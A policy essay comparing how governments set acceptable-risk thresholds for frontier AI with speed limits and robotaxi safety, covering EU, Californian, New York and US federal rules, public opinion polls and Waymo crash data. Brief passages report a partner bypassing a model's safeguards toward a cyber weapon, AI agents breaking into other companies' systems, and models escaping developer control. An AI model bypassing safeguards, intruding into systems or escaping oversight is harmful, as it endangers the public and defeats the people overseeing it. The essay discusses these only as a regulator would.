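The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025. Meta refused to sign it. Signatories must write down how they decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. They must also define measurable tiers of risk based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and they may not go ahead if they judge the risk unacceptable. The Code lets each company choose the acceptable level, whereas Britain's safety regulator chose the 1-in-10,000 limit that hazardous plants must meet. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to show how its practices fit the Code and Californian law.

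Another part of the AI Act covers high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. In the European Commission's 2021 proposal, Article 9 required developers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Read literally, that would oblige a developer to keep spending as long as any further reduction in risk was possible. Member states and the European Parliament negotiated a softer text, which became law in 2024. Developers must now reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", and the duty covers only risks they can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users information. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article doesn't specify what level is acceptable.

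California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it. The law requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but gives no probability, so it sets only the severity part of a risk threshold.

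The figures seem to come mainly from other bills. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, set its damage figure at $500 million, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. California's law kept the $1 billion but lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries to 50. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to follow California's law, and the amendment lowered New York's number to 50 as well.

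The casualty and damage thresholds in California's definition are similar in size. At the federal value of a statistical life, 50 deaths cost $710 million. But nothing in either law suggests that legislators calculated this, and 50 serious injuries would cost much less. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, thousands of victims, is far higher than either state's.

The amendment also removed the strongest part of New York's bill, a ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have let a court decide what risk was unreasonable. Without it, the state mostly enforces promises that companies write for themselves. The maximum fine for a first violation also fell from $10 million to $1 million.

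According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, companies' own frameworks also served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. This gives companies a reason to promise less, since they would then have fewer commitments to break. Anthropic weakened its commitments less than two months after SB 53 took effect, though it gave a different reason and keeps a separate framework for complying with the law.

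### Bargaining in Washington

The federal government has acted more forcefully than the states but explained its decisions less. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which officials can examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing ...", treats the result as licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration would not release details of the scheme. People outside the negotiations therefore can't tell what level of risk the government considered too high in June or why it considered the risk acceptable in July.

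Meanwhile, Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The draft would let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash". The word "imminent" would exclude a danger that was large but a few years away. The draft puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas Anthropic's own policy recommends that the developer make a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely and that outsiders judge whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic may have asked for what it thought Congress would pass. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that the company called "not precise enough" and agreed to rewrite.

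Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" describes three rival proposals that were before Congress on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and all would leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties without being instructed to, and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

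Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act differs most from Anthropic's draft. Under Schiff's bill, a developer would have to wait for approval before releasing an advanced model, while under Anthropic's, the government would have to go to court to stop one.

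## What people say they accept from AI and what they accept in use

No law sets how likely an AI catastrophe can be before a developer must stop, but researchers have asked the public where the limit should be. The answers are much stricter than any company's threshold. More than a billion people use AI, but this is poor evidence that they accept a higher risk than they say, because one person's use barely changes the risk of a catastrophe. Self-driving cars are a better test of what people accept in use, because they have now covered enough miles for researchers to count the crashes.

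### A 1% gamble

In the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), researchers asked 933 Australians how much risk from AI they would accept. University of Queensland psychologist Michael Noetel reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026) that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. About 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a delay of 50 years. Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives.

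If the other half would take that gamble, at least 44% of respondents both wanted aviation-level safety and accepted a 1% risk of catastrophe, which is far higher than the risk airline passengers accept. These respondents may have had today's chatbots in mind for one question and much more powerful systems for the other. They may also accept more risk for a larger benefit, as Starr claimed in 1969.

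The half who refused were more cautious than their own life expectancy would justify. Take someone with 40 years left to live, who is offered 20 more in return for a chance $p$ of dying now. The gamble breaks even when

$$(1 - p) \times 60 = 40, \qquad p = \frac{1}{3}$$

Refusing at 1% therefore suggests that people also care about their children or later generations, doubt that AI would deliver the benefits, or object to anyone gambling with everybody's lives. Noetel's article does not give the survey's definition of a catastrophe. The definition matters because the gamble would be better for each person if a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity than if it killed everyone.

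Support for a ten-year delay is easier to defend than support for a 50-year one. If the catastrophe is extinction, cutting the risk from 5% to 0.5% prevents 360 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI halved the death rate, as in one of Charles Jones's scenarios, each year of delay would lead to about 30 million more deaths. Ten years would lead to 300 million, slightly fewer than the delay prevents, and 50 years to 1.5 billion. To justify the longer delay, its supporters must expect much less from AI or give weight to the people whom extinction would prevent from being born. Or they may be endorsing safety without weighing the deaths that delay would cause, like people who offer about the same sum for a large cut in road risk as for a small one.

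Some of the questions had no middle option. On one of them, 74% of respondents worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. Those figures include any respondents who thought the government would probably get it about right.

### Four thousand times riskier

Noetel also argues that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than the public expects. The article sets aviation's 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight beside forecasters' estimates of a 2% to 12% risk of AI catastrophe by 2100. The lower estimate is 600,000 times the risk of a flight, but that ratio compares one flight with 75 years of AI.

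The 4,000 seems to compare deaths per year. Noetel likens the risk from AI to five Dreamliner crashes a day, which at 300 people per plane would be about 550,000 deaths a year. Commercial flights kill about 150. Converting the forecasters' 2% in the same way, and assuming that the catastrophe would kill everyone, gives

$$\frac{2\% \times 8 \text{ billion}}{75 \text{ years}} \approx 2.1 \text{ million a year} \qquad \frac{2.1 \text{ million}}{150} \approx 14{,}000$$

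If the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the multiple would be about 1,400. The published figure lies between the two, so it is reasonable if the forecasts are right. But the 150 comes from accident records, while the forecasts concern an event that has never happened.

"As safe as aviation" is also ambiguous. If it means that AI may cause no more expected deaths a year than aviation does, the chance of AI causing human extinction must stay below about 1 in 53 million a year, and no developer could show that its models met that limit. If it means that each use of a chatbot may be no riskier than a flight, chatbots used daily by a billion people could kill 12,000 people a year and still meet the standard. Few respondents could have been thinking of either number.

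### Worry and tolerance in other polls

Most other polls measure worry, and few ask how much risk people would accept. The closest substitute is a question about whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits. In a 2026 poll by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, 64% said they did, up 12 points from 2024. Only 46% said so in a January 2026 poll described in the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), although almost two-thirds thought AI was moving too fast. Part of the difference probably comes from the answers people could choose. In Lowy's poll, another 34% said the benefits outweigh the risks, so almost everyone took a side.

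A quarter of Australians say AI presents a risk of human extinction within 20 years, up from 20% in 2023, according to Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025). But someone who puts the chance at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both agree with that statement, and agreeing doesn't show whether they think the risk is worth taking.

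UQ News (2026) describes an expert panel that judged 5 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes, even if governments and companies adopted pragmatic safeguards over the next five years. Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said the nuclear power and aviation industries would not tolerate such risks. But the panel counted financial and political harms as well as deaths, so the catastrophes it considered are not directly comparable with plane crashes or reactor accidents.

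American opinion is milder. Since April 2024 the sociologist Jason Jones has asked 11 people a day whether they support further development of AI, on a scale from −3 to +3. Jones (2026) reports in *Support for AI Development* that average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to a still slightly positive 0.46 in the last 30 days before June 2026. Support was 0.2 points higher for each step on a ten-point scale of willingness to take risks, so the respondents most willing to take risks were about two points more favourable than the least willing. The respondents take paid online surveys and may be more comfortable with technology than other Americans. The pattern is still relevant to Growiec and Prettner's worry that the people who decide about AI will be unusually willing to gamble.

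### What using a chatbot reveals

Someone could dismiss all these answers because people who say they want aviation-level safety still use chatbots. Companies keep investing heavily in new models, which suggests that investors expect the public to keep using them.

For some risks this is fair evidence. A user who types private details into a chatbot bears much of the risk of a leak, and many people decide not to do so. SARA's respondents named privacy more often than any other barrier to using AI, at 57%, and 32% said they did not trust the companies.

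Catastrophic risk is different because the user gets the benefit while everyone shares the danger. Suppose AI development has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and a billion users contribute equally to that risk by funding the development as customers. If one of them stops, the chance falls by 1 in 100 billion. At the US government's value of $14.2 million per life, that reduction is worth about a hundredth of a cent to the person who stops and about $1.1 million to all 8 billion people together. Anyone who gets even a cent's worth of help from a chatbot therefore personally gains by using it, whether they think a 1% risk is acceptable or not. The assumption of equal shares is crude. A developer might also carry on without the lost customer, but then quitting would reduce the risk even less.

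Investment is also flawed evidence of what risks people accept, for the same reason. An investor collects the profits if AI goes well and loses no more than anyone else if it kills everyone. The freeway drivers in van Benthem's study were in a similar but milder position, because they bore a substantial part of the extra crash risk themselves.

### Votes

A vote would be better evidence of what people accept than their use of AI, because a law binds everyone and the voter gets the added safety along with the drawbacks. But few people have voted on AI. Before Australia's election in May 2025, the Greens supported an AI safety institute and an AI law, while neither Labor nor the Liberal–National coalition had a clear position, according to Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Labor won easily, and the Greens' share of first-preference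 votes stayed at about 12%.

Late that year, the new government dropped a plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk uses of AI. The Centre for Future Work's *Government light touch regulation* attributes the decision partly to pressure from business groups, which argued that the rules would hold back productivity. The government did announce an AI safety institute. Dropping the guardrails fits James Q. Wilson's theory, since a few companies would have borne much of the cost, while the benefit would have been spread across the population.

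*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) concludes that campaigners' warnings about extinction have produced no sustained public mobilisation. It suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection with their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but Australians who cared about AI also had housing, health care and taxes to vote on, and only one sizeable party offered a clear position on AI. So, as with the German speed limit, the election results cannot show that the polls were wrong.

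### How much safer than a human driver

People can judge self-driving cars against a risk they already know. In a 2018 survey, Peng Liu and colleagues asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, from human drivers or from self-driving cars. According to Koopman and Widen's summary in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), people would tolerate self-driving cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would find them broadly acceptable only if they were about 100 times as safe. If all American cars drove themselves, the first standard would allow roughly 7,300 to 9,200 road deaths a year and the second about 370, compared with 36,640 projected for 2025.

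The respondents faced no consequences for their caution, but waiting for safer cars can lead to deaths. Kalra and Groves argued in a 2017 RAND report that self-driving cars should be deployed even if they are only 10% safer than human drivers. Replacing every driver with such cars would save about 3,700 Americans a year who would otherwise die while the public waited for a fivefold improvement.

But nobody could confirm a 10% improvement quickly. Koopman and Widen put the American road death rate at about one per 74 million miles, so about 30 billion miles of driving would produce around 400 deaths. Chance moves a total of 400 by about 20 in either direction, so a 10% fall, or 40 deaths, would be just large enough to notice. Demanding a large margin of safety is partly a sensible response to this problem.

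### Counting robotaxi crashes

Waymo, which Alphabet owns, runs the largest driverless taxi service. Its crashes are hard to compare with those of human drivers because American self-driving car companies have had to report even slight contact, while drivers report only about half of all crashes to the police.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, reviewed companies' incident reports from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, incidents off public roads and incidents in which the automation was not driving, they had 736 crashes involving several companies. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They judged that 22% of the crashes might have met this test, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Waymo's rate was 1.28 such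 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas.

Estimates of how much safer driverless cars are depend heavily on the human baseline. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which summarizes a study by Teoh and two colleagues at the insurers' institute, reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 4% higher. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. It adjusts the human rate to match the streets its cars use, which are often the crowded ones where people crash most. Teoh and colleagues compared its cars with drivers across the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland. They also counted less serious crashes and used data that end earlier.

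Waymo's newest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. Its cars had about 183 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 expected of human drivers. Waymo raised the expected number to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that human drivers don't report. Without that adjustment, the expected number is about 696 and the reduction is 74%.

| Measure | Reduction compared with human drivers | Times as safe |
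|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crashes, 2021–24 (Teoh and colleagues) | 68% | 3.2 |
| Injury crashes, 2021–24 (Teoh and colleagues) | 81% | 5.3 |
| Injury crashes to June 2026 (Waymo) | 82% | 5.6 |
| The same, without the adjustment for unreported crashes | 74% | 3.8 |
| Crashes with serious injury or death to June 2026 (Waymo) | 95% | 19 |

Waymo's cars are therefore around the safety level that Liu's respondents would tolerate, and far short of 100 times as safe. The injury figures overstate their safety because almost half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. The cars are also newer than average, but this seems to matter little. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study of 25.3 million miles in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven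 cars and 90% lower than for the latest human-driven models.

There is much less evidence on deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 over that distance. Cars as dangerous as human-driven ones would have had a one-in-three chance of avoiding a fatal crash too. The 95% figure combines deaths with serious injuries and is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected. Allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

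### A careful and competent driver

The average human driver is a low standard in one respect, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. Teoh and colleagues note that their comparison is with how people actually drive, not how well a person could drive. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a stricter comparison. It requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and the roads safer overall.

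Suppose careful and competent drivers have 40% fewer crashes than average, or about 2.4 per million miles in the American cities that Teoh and colleagues studied. A self-driving car with three crashes per million miles would be safer than the average driver but would fail the British test. Waymo's cars, at 1.28, would pass easily. The 40% is hypothetical because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention. British officials will have to estimate careful drivers' crash rate or judge the cars' behaviour in particular situations.

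### When a lower average is not enough

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks being safer than human drivers on average is only the first requirement for these cars. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that every American car drives itself and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone killed is a child hit at a school crossing by a car running a red light. He expects the public to reject those cars, and thinks it would be right to.

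Expected welfare favours the cars, since they save 30,000 lives. *Ex ante* contractualism might not, because the danger falls so heavily on one group. Each of the roughly 50 million American schoolchildren would face a 1 in 5,000 yearly risk, nearly twice the average American's present risk of dying on the road.

Koopman would therefore set several minimum standards and require a car to meet each one, however well it does on the others. Besides having no higher average risk, the car should be as good at avoiding crashes as a competent professional driver, obey traffic law, have no known safety defect and not shift danger onto an identifiable group such as pedestrians.

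A fixed rule against shifting risk from one group to another can lead to more deaths. Koopman and Widen quote a case in which self-driving cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Banning the cars would save the 100 pedestrians but result in 900 more deaths overall. It would be better to make the company fix the danger to pedestrians while the cars keep running, unless the fix would take years or the company had little reason to make it.

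So far, the data do not show Waymo shifting risk onto people outside its cars. The company reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. Teoh and colleagues found a 19% higher rate of crashes with cyclists, but that was based on only three crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that over Waymo's first 56.7 million miles, the biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Nearly half of the 183 injury crashes to June 2026 were rear-end collisions. Other drivers probably caused most of these, as Waymo cars seldom hit the car in front, but Koopman would still ask whether a better-driven car could have avoided some of them.

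His strongest argument is about failures that can't be predicted from past crashes. Human drivers make mistakes separately, but every car in a fleet runs the same software. A faulty update could cause dozens of serious crashes before the company withdrew it, and a power cut could disrupt hundreds of cars at once. Self-driving cars therefore turn some individual risk into societal risk. Cheap driverless travel could also put more cars on the road. At Waymo's 68% lower crash rate, driving would have to more than triple before total crashes rose, but if the cars were only 10% safer, about 11% more driving would cancel the benefit.

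Koopman's prediction about public reaction has some support. Teoh and colleagues say that two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and end two companies' programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and in 2023 a car run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, dragged a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. There were grounds for concern beyond the crashes themselves. Uber's cars had driven far fewer miles than human drivers cover, on average, for each death, and Cruise had failed to report its crash fully to federal regulators. Waymo, however, has kept growing. It drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, while federal investigators were examining a crash in which one of its cars hit a nine-year-old near a school.

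Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, complains in *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) that people want driverless cars to make no mistakes, yet put up with human drivers whose crashes kill over 36,000 Americans a year. Some of this double standard is defensible, because drivers choose their speed and share the danger, while a pedestrian has no say in what software a company puts on the road. But pedestrians have no say in how human drivers behave either, so this explains a demand for safer machines better than it explains a demand for machines 100 times safer.

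### The gap on the roads and the gap in AI

On the roads, researchers can measure the gap between what people say and what they do. Most Americans favoured the 55 mph limit, but few always obeyed it. Robotaxis have a measurable gap in the other direction, because people want them to be several times safer than the human drivers they already tolerate. For advanced AI, only what people say is clear. Half of SARA's respondents refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe, but no one knows the actual risk. If forecasters are right that it is 2% to 12% by 2100, at least half of Australians have said they would not accept it. If it is one in a million, almost everyone's behaviour may be consistent with their answers.

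Drivers who broke the 55 mph limit also showed Congress that they disliked obeying it. Using a chatbot doesn't provide similar evidence about a law that would slow the development of more dangerous models, because chatbot users aren't breaking any rule and most could keep using today's models under such a law. That makes it easy to support a delay in a survey. Supporting it would be harder if the delay also held back a cancer treatment or let a rival country take the lead.

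## From road rules to AI thresholds

Many people say they want very little risk from AI, but on the roads neither opinion polls nor economists' calculations have had the last word. The history of speed limits suggests that AI will go the same way. The argument runs:

1. Politicians settled speed limits by bargaining, and the results departed from what analysts recommended.
2. The conditions that led to bargaining over speed limits are also present in AI.
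3. AI lacks the conditions that gave nuclear power and aviation their numerical limits.
4. Therefore governments will settle limits on AI risk by bargaining.

Each premise needs some correction. The conclusion is more likely to hold over the next few years than in the long run, because legislatures could create some of the missing conditions.

### How far speed limits departed from the analysis

Road rules may depart less from cost-benefit analysis than they seem to. Legislators who trusted the National Academy panel in 1987 expected a higher speed limit on rural interstates to save about a million hours of travel for each extra death, a trade that most economists would have accepted. When Illinois raised the age at which older drivers must take a road test, there was little evidence that such tests save lives. The federal transport department uses a value of a statistical life when it writes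 safety standards for cars, so analysis has shaped part of road safety.

But bargaining also produced large errors in both directions. Congress repealed the national speed limit in 1995 despite a federal estimate of 4,750 more deaths a year. Welsh ministers cut their limit to 20 mph although their own analysis put the net cost at £4.5 billion. The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Bargaining decided the limits, and knowing the analysis would not have helped much in predicting them.

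The car standards matter more for AI than speed limits do. Both concern the same deaths on the same roads, but an agency writes the car standards and has to publish its reasons. Who decides, and under what duties, seems to matter more than the subject of the decision.

### AI on the six predictors

The studies of American regulators suggested six conditions that affect how much weight analysis gets. The table shows how AI scores on each, mainly for the United States.

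| Predictor | AI in December 2026 | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Measurability | No catastrophes to count and no agreed way to estimate their probability | Bargaining |
| Who gains and who bears the risk | Limits would cost a few companies a lot, while everyone shares the danger | Bargaining |
| Agencies | The Commerce Department decides by letter, with no duty to publish reasons | Bargaining |
| Court review | Little so far, though some proposals would add it | Bargaining |
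| Disasters | Serious incidents, but no mass deaths | Neither clearly |
| Public attention | Low in 2025, much higher since the summer of 2026 | Bargaining |

Five of the six rows favour bargaining. This is a tally of judgements, and the rows overlap. For example, an agency that can't measure a risk will also struggle to give reasons for a limit on it.

The clearest difficulty in setting thresholds for AI is measuring the risk. Engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do so for a system that people use for almost anything, so an AI risk estimate covers only some of the possible failures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts, and participants thought many current methods give a lower bound on risk. A lower bound can show that a model exceeds a limit but not that it is within one.

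Most current risk models also assume that the steps of an attack succeed or fail independently. Suppose an attack has five steps and an AI model gives criminals a 50% chance at each. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time:

$$0.5^5 \approx 3\%$$

But a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If success at one step guaranteed success at the rest, the attack would succeed 50% of the time, 16 times as often as if the steps were independent. Analysts could estimate how each pair of steps is linked, but five steps make 10 pairs and ten steps make 45, with little data on any of them.

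The Commerce Department's intervention in June 2026 shows the current role of agencies and courts. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, recounts that on 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone within hours. The department didn't publish the legal basis and probably used a type of letter that requires no prior public comment.

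The two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had bypassed the model's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said a tester had found a few minor weaknesses that other public models could also find. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless". Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that two weeks later the department let a list of named partners use one of the models again because it had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place". Economists could work out the price EPA put on a cancer case because EPA published its estimates, but nobody outside the negotiations could work out a comparable figure from these letters.

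The broader scheme for reviewing models has the same problem. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June executive order behind the scheme relies on broad presidential discretion and tries to bypass the courts. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know in October which models it covered. The European Union's code of practice does somewhat better because it at least makes companies write down their criteria.

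### Low attention and who decides

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and found that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. According to research they cite, elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues the public ranks low. They therefore expected American policy to favour the industry, which has a strong lobby and had begun to fund election campaigns.

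This seems to conflict with the EPA studies, in which low attention left more room for analysis. The results differ because EPA decisions went to officials who had to publish a risk estimate for each pesticide, while AI decisions have gone to officials without that duty and to the companies themselves. Low attention to AI therefore produces private bargaining.

Attention has risen since that survey. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into another company's systems, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) presents this as an unusual moment of agreement between the parties. In a letter to Senate leaders published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), signatories including Public Citizen, one of the groups that had sued over the 55 mph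 limit in 1986, cited the summer's incidents and asked that the government, not companies, set binding standards. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

More attention may not produce a limit on catastrophic risk. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people, warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and warnings about extinction had the least in every demographic group. The test predates the 2026 incidents, but if its results still hold, Congress could satisfy worried voters with rules on children's chatbots and leave catastrophic risk to the people who already handle it.

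### Drivers and developers

The strongest objection to treating limits on AI risk like speed limits is that they create opposite political pressures. Most voters drive, so raising the speed limit gave most of them a benefit they noticed every day. A limit on AI risk would most visibly burden a few companies. In James Q. Wilson's terms, speed limits are closer to majoritarian politics and AI limits to entrepreneurial politics.

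The objection is correct, but it changes who is likely to win more than it changes the method. Companies facing a scattered public should do well in the details, and so far they have. The administration planned a 90-day window for reviewing new models, then cut it to 30 days after industry leaders argued that the longer window would slow American AI relative to China, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. The public argument was about competition, not about how many dangerous flaws reviewers would miss with 60 fewer days. Missouri's Senator Burger had settled on 75 mph instead of 79 in much the same way.

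The thresholds in Anthropic's leaked draft bill are also borrowed. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which are essentially California's figures. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. That is plausible, since the Commerce Department needed only a letter to stop a release in June.

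Federal AI bills have also traded safety powers against state authority, as highway bills once traded speed limits against construction money. In July the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act proposed uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. In September, Senate negotiators discussed a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The same draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By December none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.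 The summer's incidents and the November elections probably explain the shift better than any new estimate of the risk.

### Nuclear power was new once

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, people from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed thresholds with AI developers and officials. Some participants warned that AI is too new and too general for numbers like aviation's one in a billion. Others answered that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss its thresholds, according to an account of the meeting on the OECD's AI website.

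History partly supports the second group, because regulators have been able to choose a number without good measurements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission never derived its 0.1% goal from anything, and the first "virtually safe" cancer risk was chosen arbitrarily, by its author's account.

Regulators need failure data to check whether a technology meets a risk limit. Analysts could compare a reactor with a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year because pumps and valves fail often enough to count. An AI regulator could set the same limit today, but no developer could show that its model met it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, published in 2026, still lists as unsolved how to define acceptable AI risk in a way that is meaningfully tied to harm.

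AI also lacks an agency with the power to impose such a limit. The nuclear regulator had authority from Congress decades before it wrote safety goals, and it still took seven years after Three Mile Island to finish them. Congress has given no agency a general power to license AI models, and since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic importance. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that the Court's rulings leave only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, which anyone can download.

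The premise is true today, but Congress could create the agency by passing one law. The test depends on research, which legislation can't speed up much.

### No second round

Societies can correct a badly chosen speed limit because road deaths are frequent and governments count them, but detecting the harm can take decades. Iowa has 260 road deaths a year, and that number varies by about 16 in either direction by chance, so Iowa alone would need about 20 years to detect seven extra deaths a year. Researchers could estimate the effect of higher limits only by pooling decades of records from many states. An unpopular limit is also easy to change. Wales, for example, softened its 20 mph policy within a year.

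AI catastrophes provide no such record. Suppose the true chance of one is either 1% a year or 0.1% a year. The chance of ten quiet years is

$$0.99^{10} \approx 90\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.999^{10} \approx 99\%$$

After a decade without a catastrophe, a government would therefore have learned almost nothing about which of the two risks it had accepted, even though one is ten times the other. If the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to revise the accepted risk. Jackson and colleagues describe the same problem with risk models, which nobody can validate against the outcomes they are meant to prevent.

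Smaller accidents could fill part of the gap. The Three Mile Island accident released little radiation, yet it led to the nuclear safety goals. The AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face may have a similar effect. But Jackson and colleagues note that AI near misses are seldom documented well. Participants in their workshop pointed to a NASA reporting system that collects safety reports airlines hesitated to send to their regulator. The gap also differs between dangers. Cyberattacks happen constantly and cause measurable financial losses, so experience could improve a limit on them, but it might not improve a limit on the risk of losing control of AI.

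This difference makes bargaining more dangerous but no less likely, and it strengthens the case for starting with a strict limit. Legislatures have found speed limits easy to loosen, while the 55 mph limit needed an oil embargo to pass. A government that starts strict can relax later, but one that lets a company publish a dangerous model's weights can't recall the copies. However, strict limits can also kill people by delaying medical progress, and those deaths are also irreversible.

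### A few companies and many governments

The 55 mph limit failed partly because most drivers broke it and states were reluctant to punish them. Developers of frontier AI are far easier to watch. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, said that it focused on "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Nuclear power similarly has few reactor owners. A limit on AI could therefore constrain developers more than a speed limit constrains drivers, regardless of how politicians set it.

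AI companies also benefit from being few. They can coordinate, they hold most of the evidence about their own models, and a government that wants to stay ahead of its rivals can't easily do without them.

Road rules offer no good parallel to the rivalry between countries over AI. States copied their neighbours' speed limits, but a high limit in Montana causes few deaths in New Jersey, and Congress could threaten to withhold highway money from a state that set its limit too high. No one can put similar financial pressure on China or the United States, and a catastrophic AI failure in one country could kill people everywhere.

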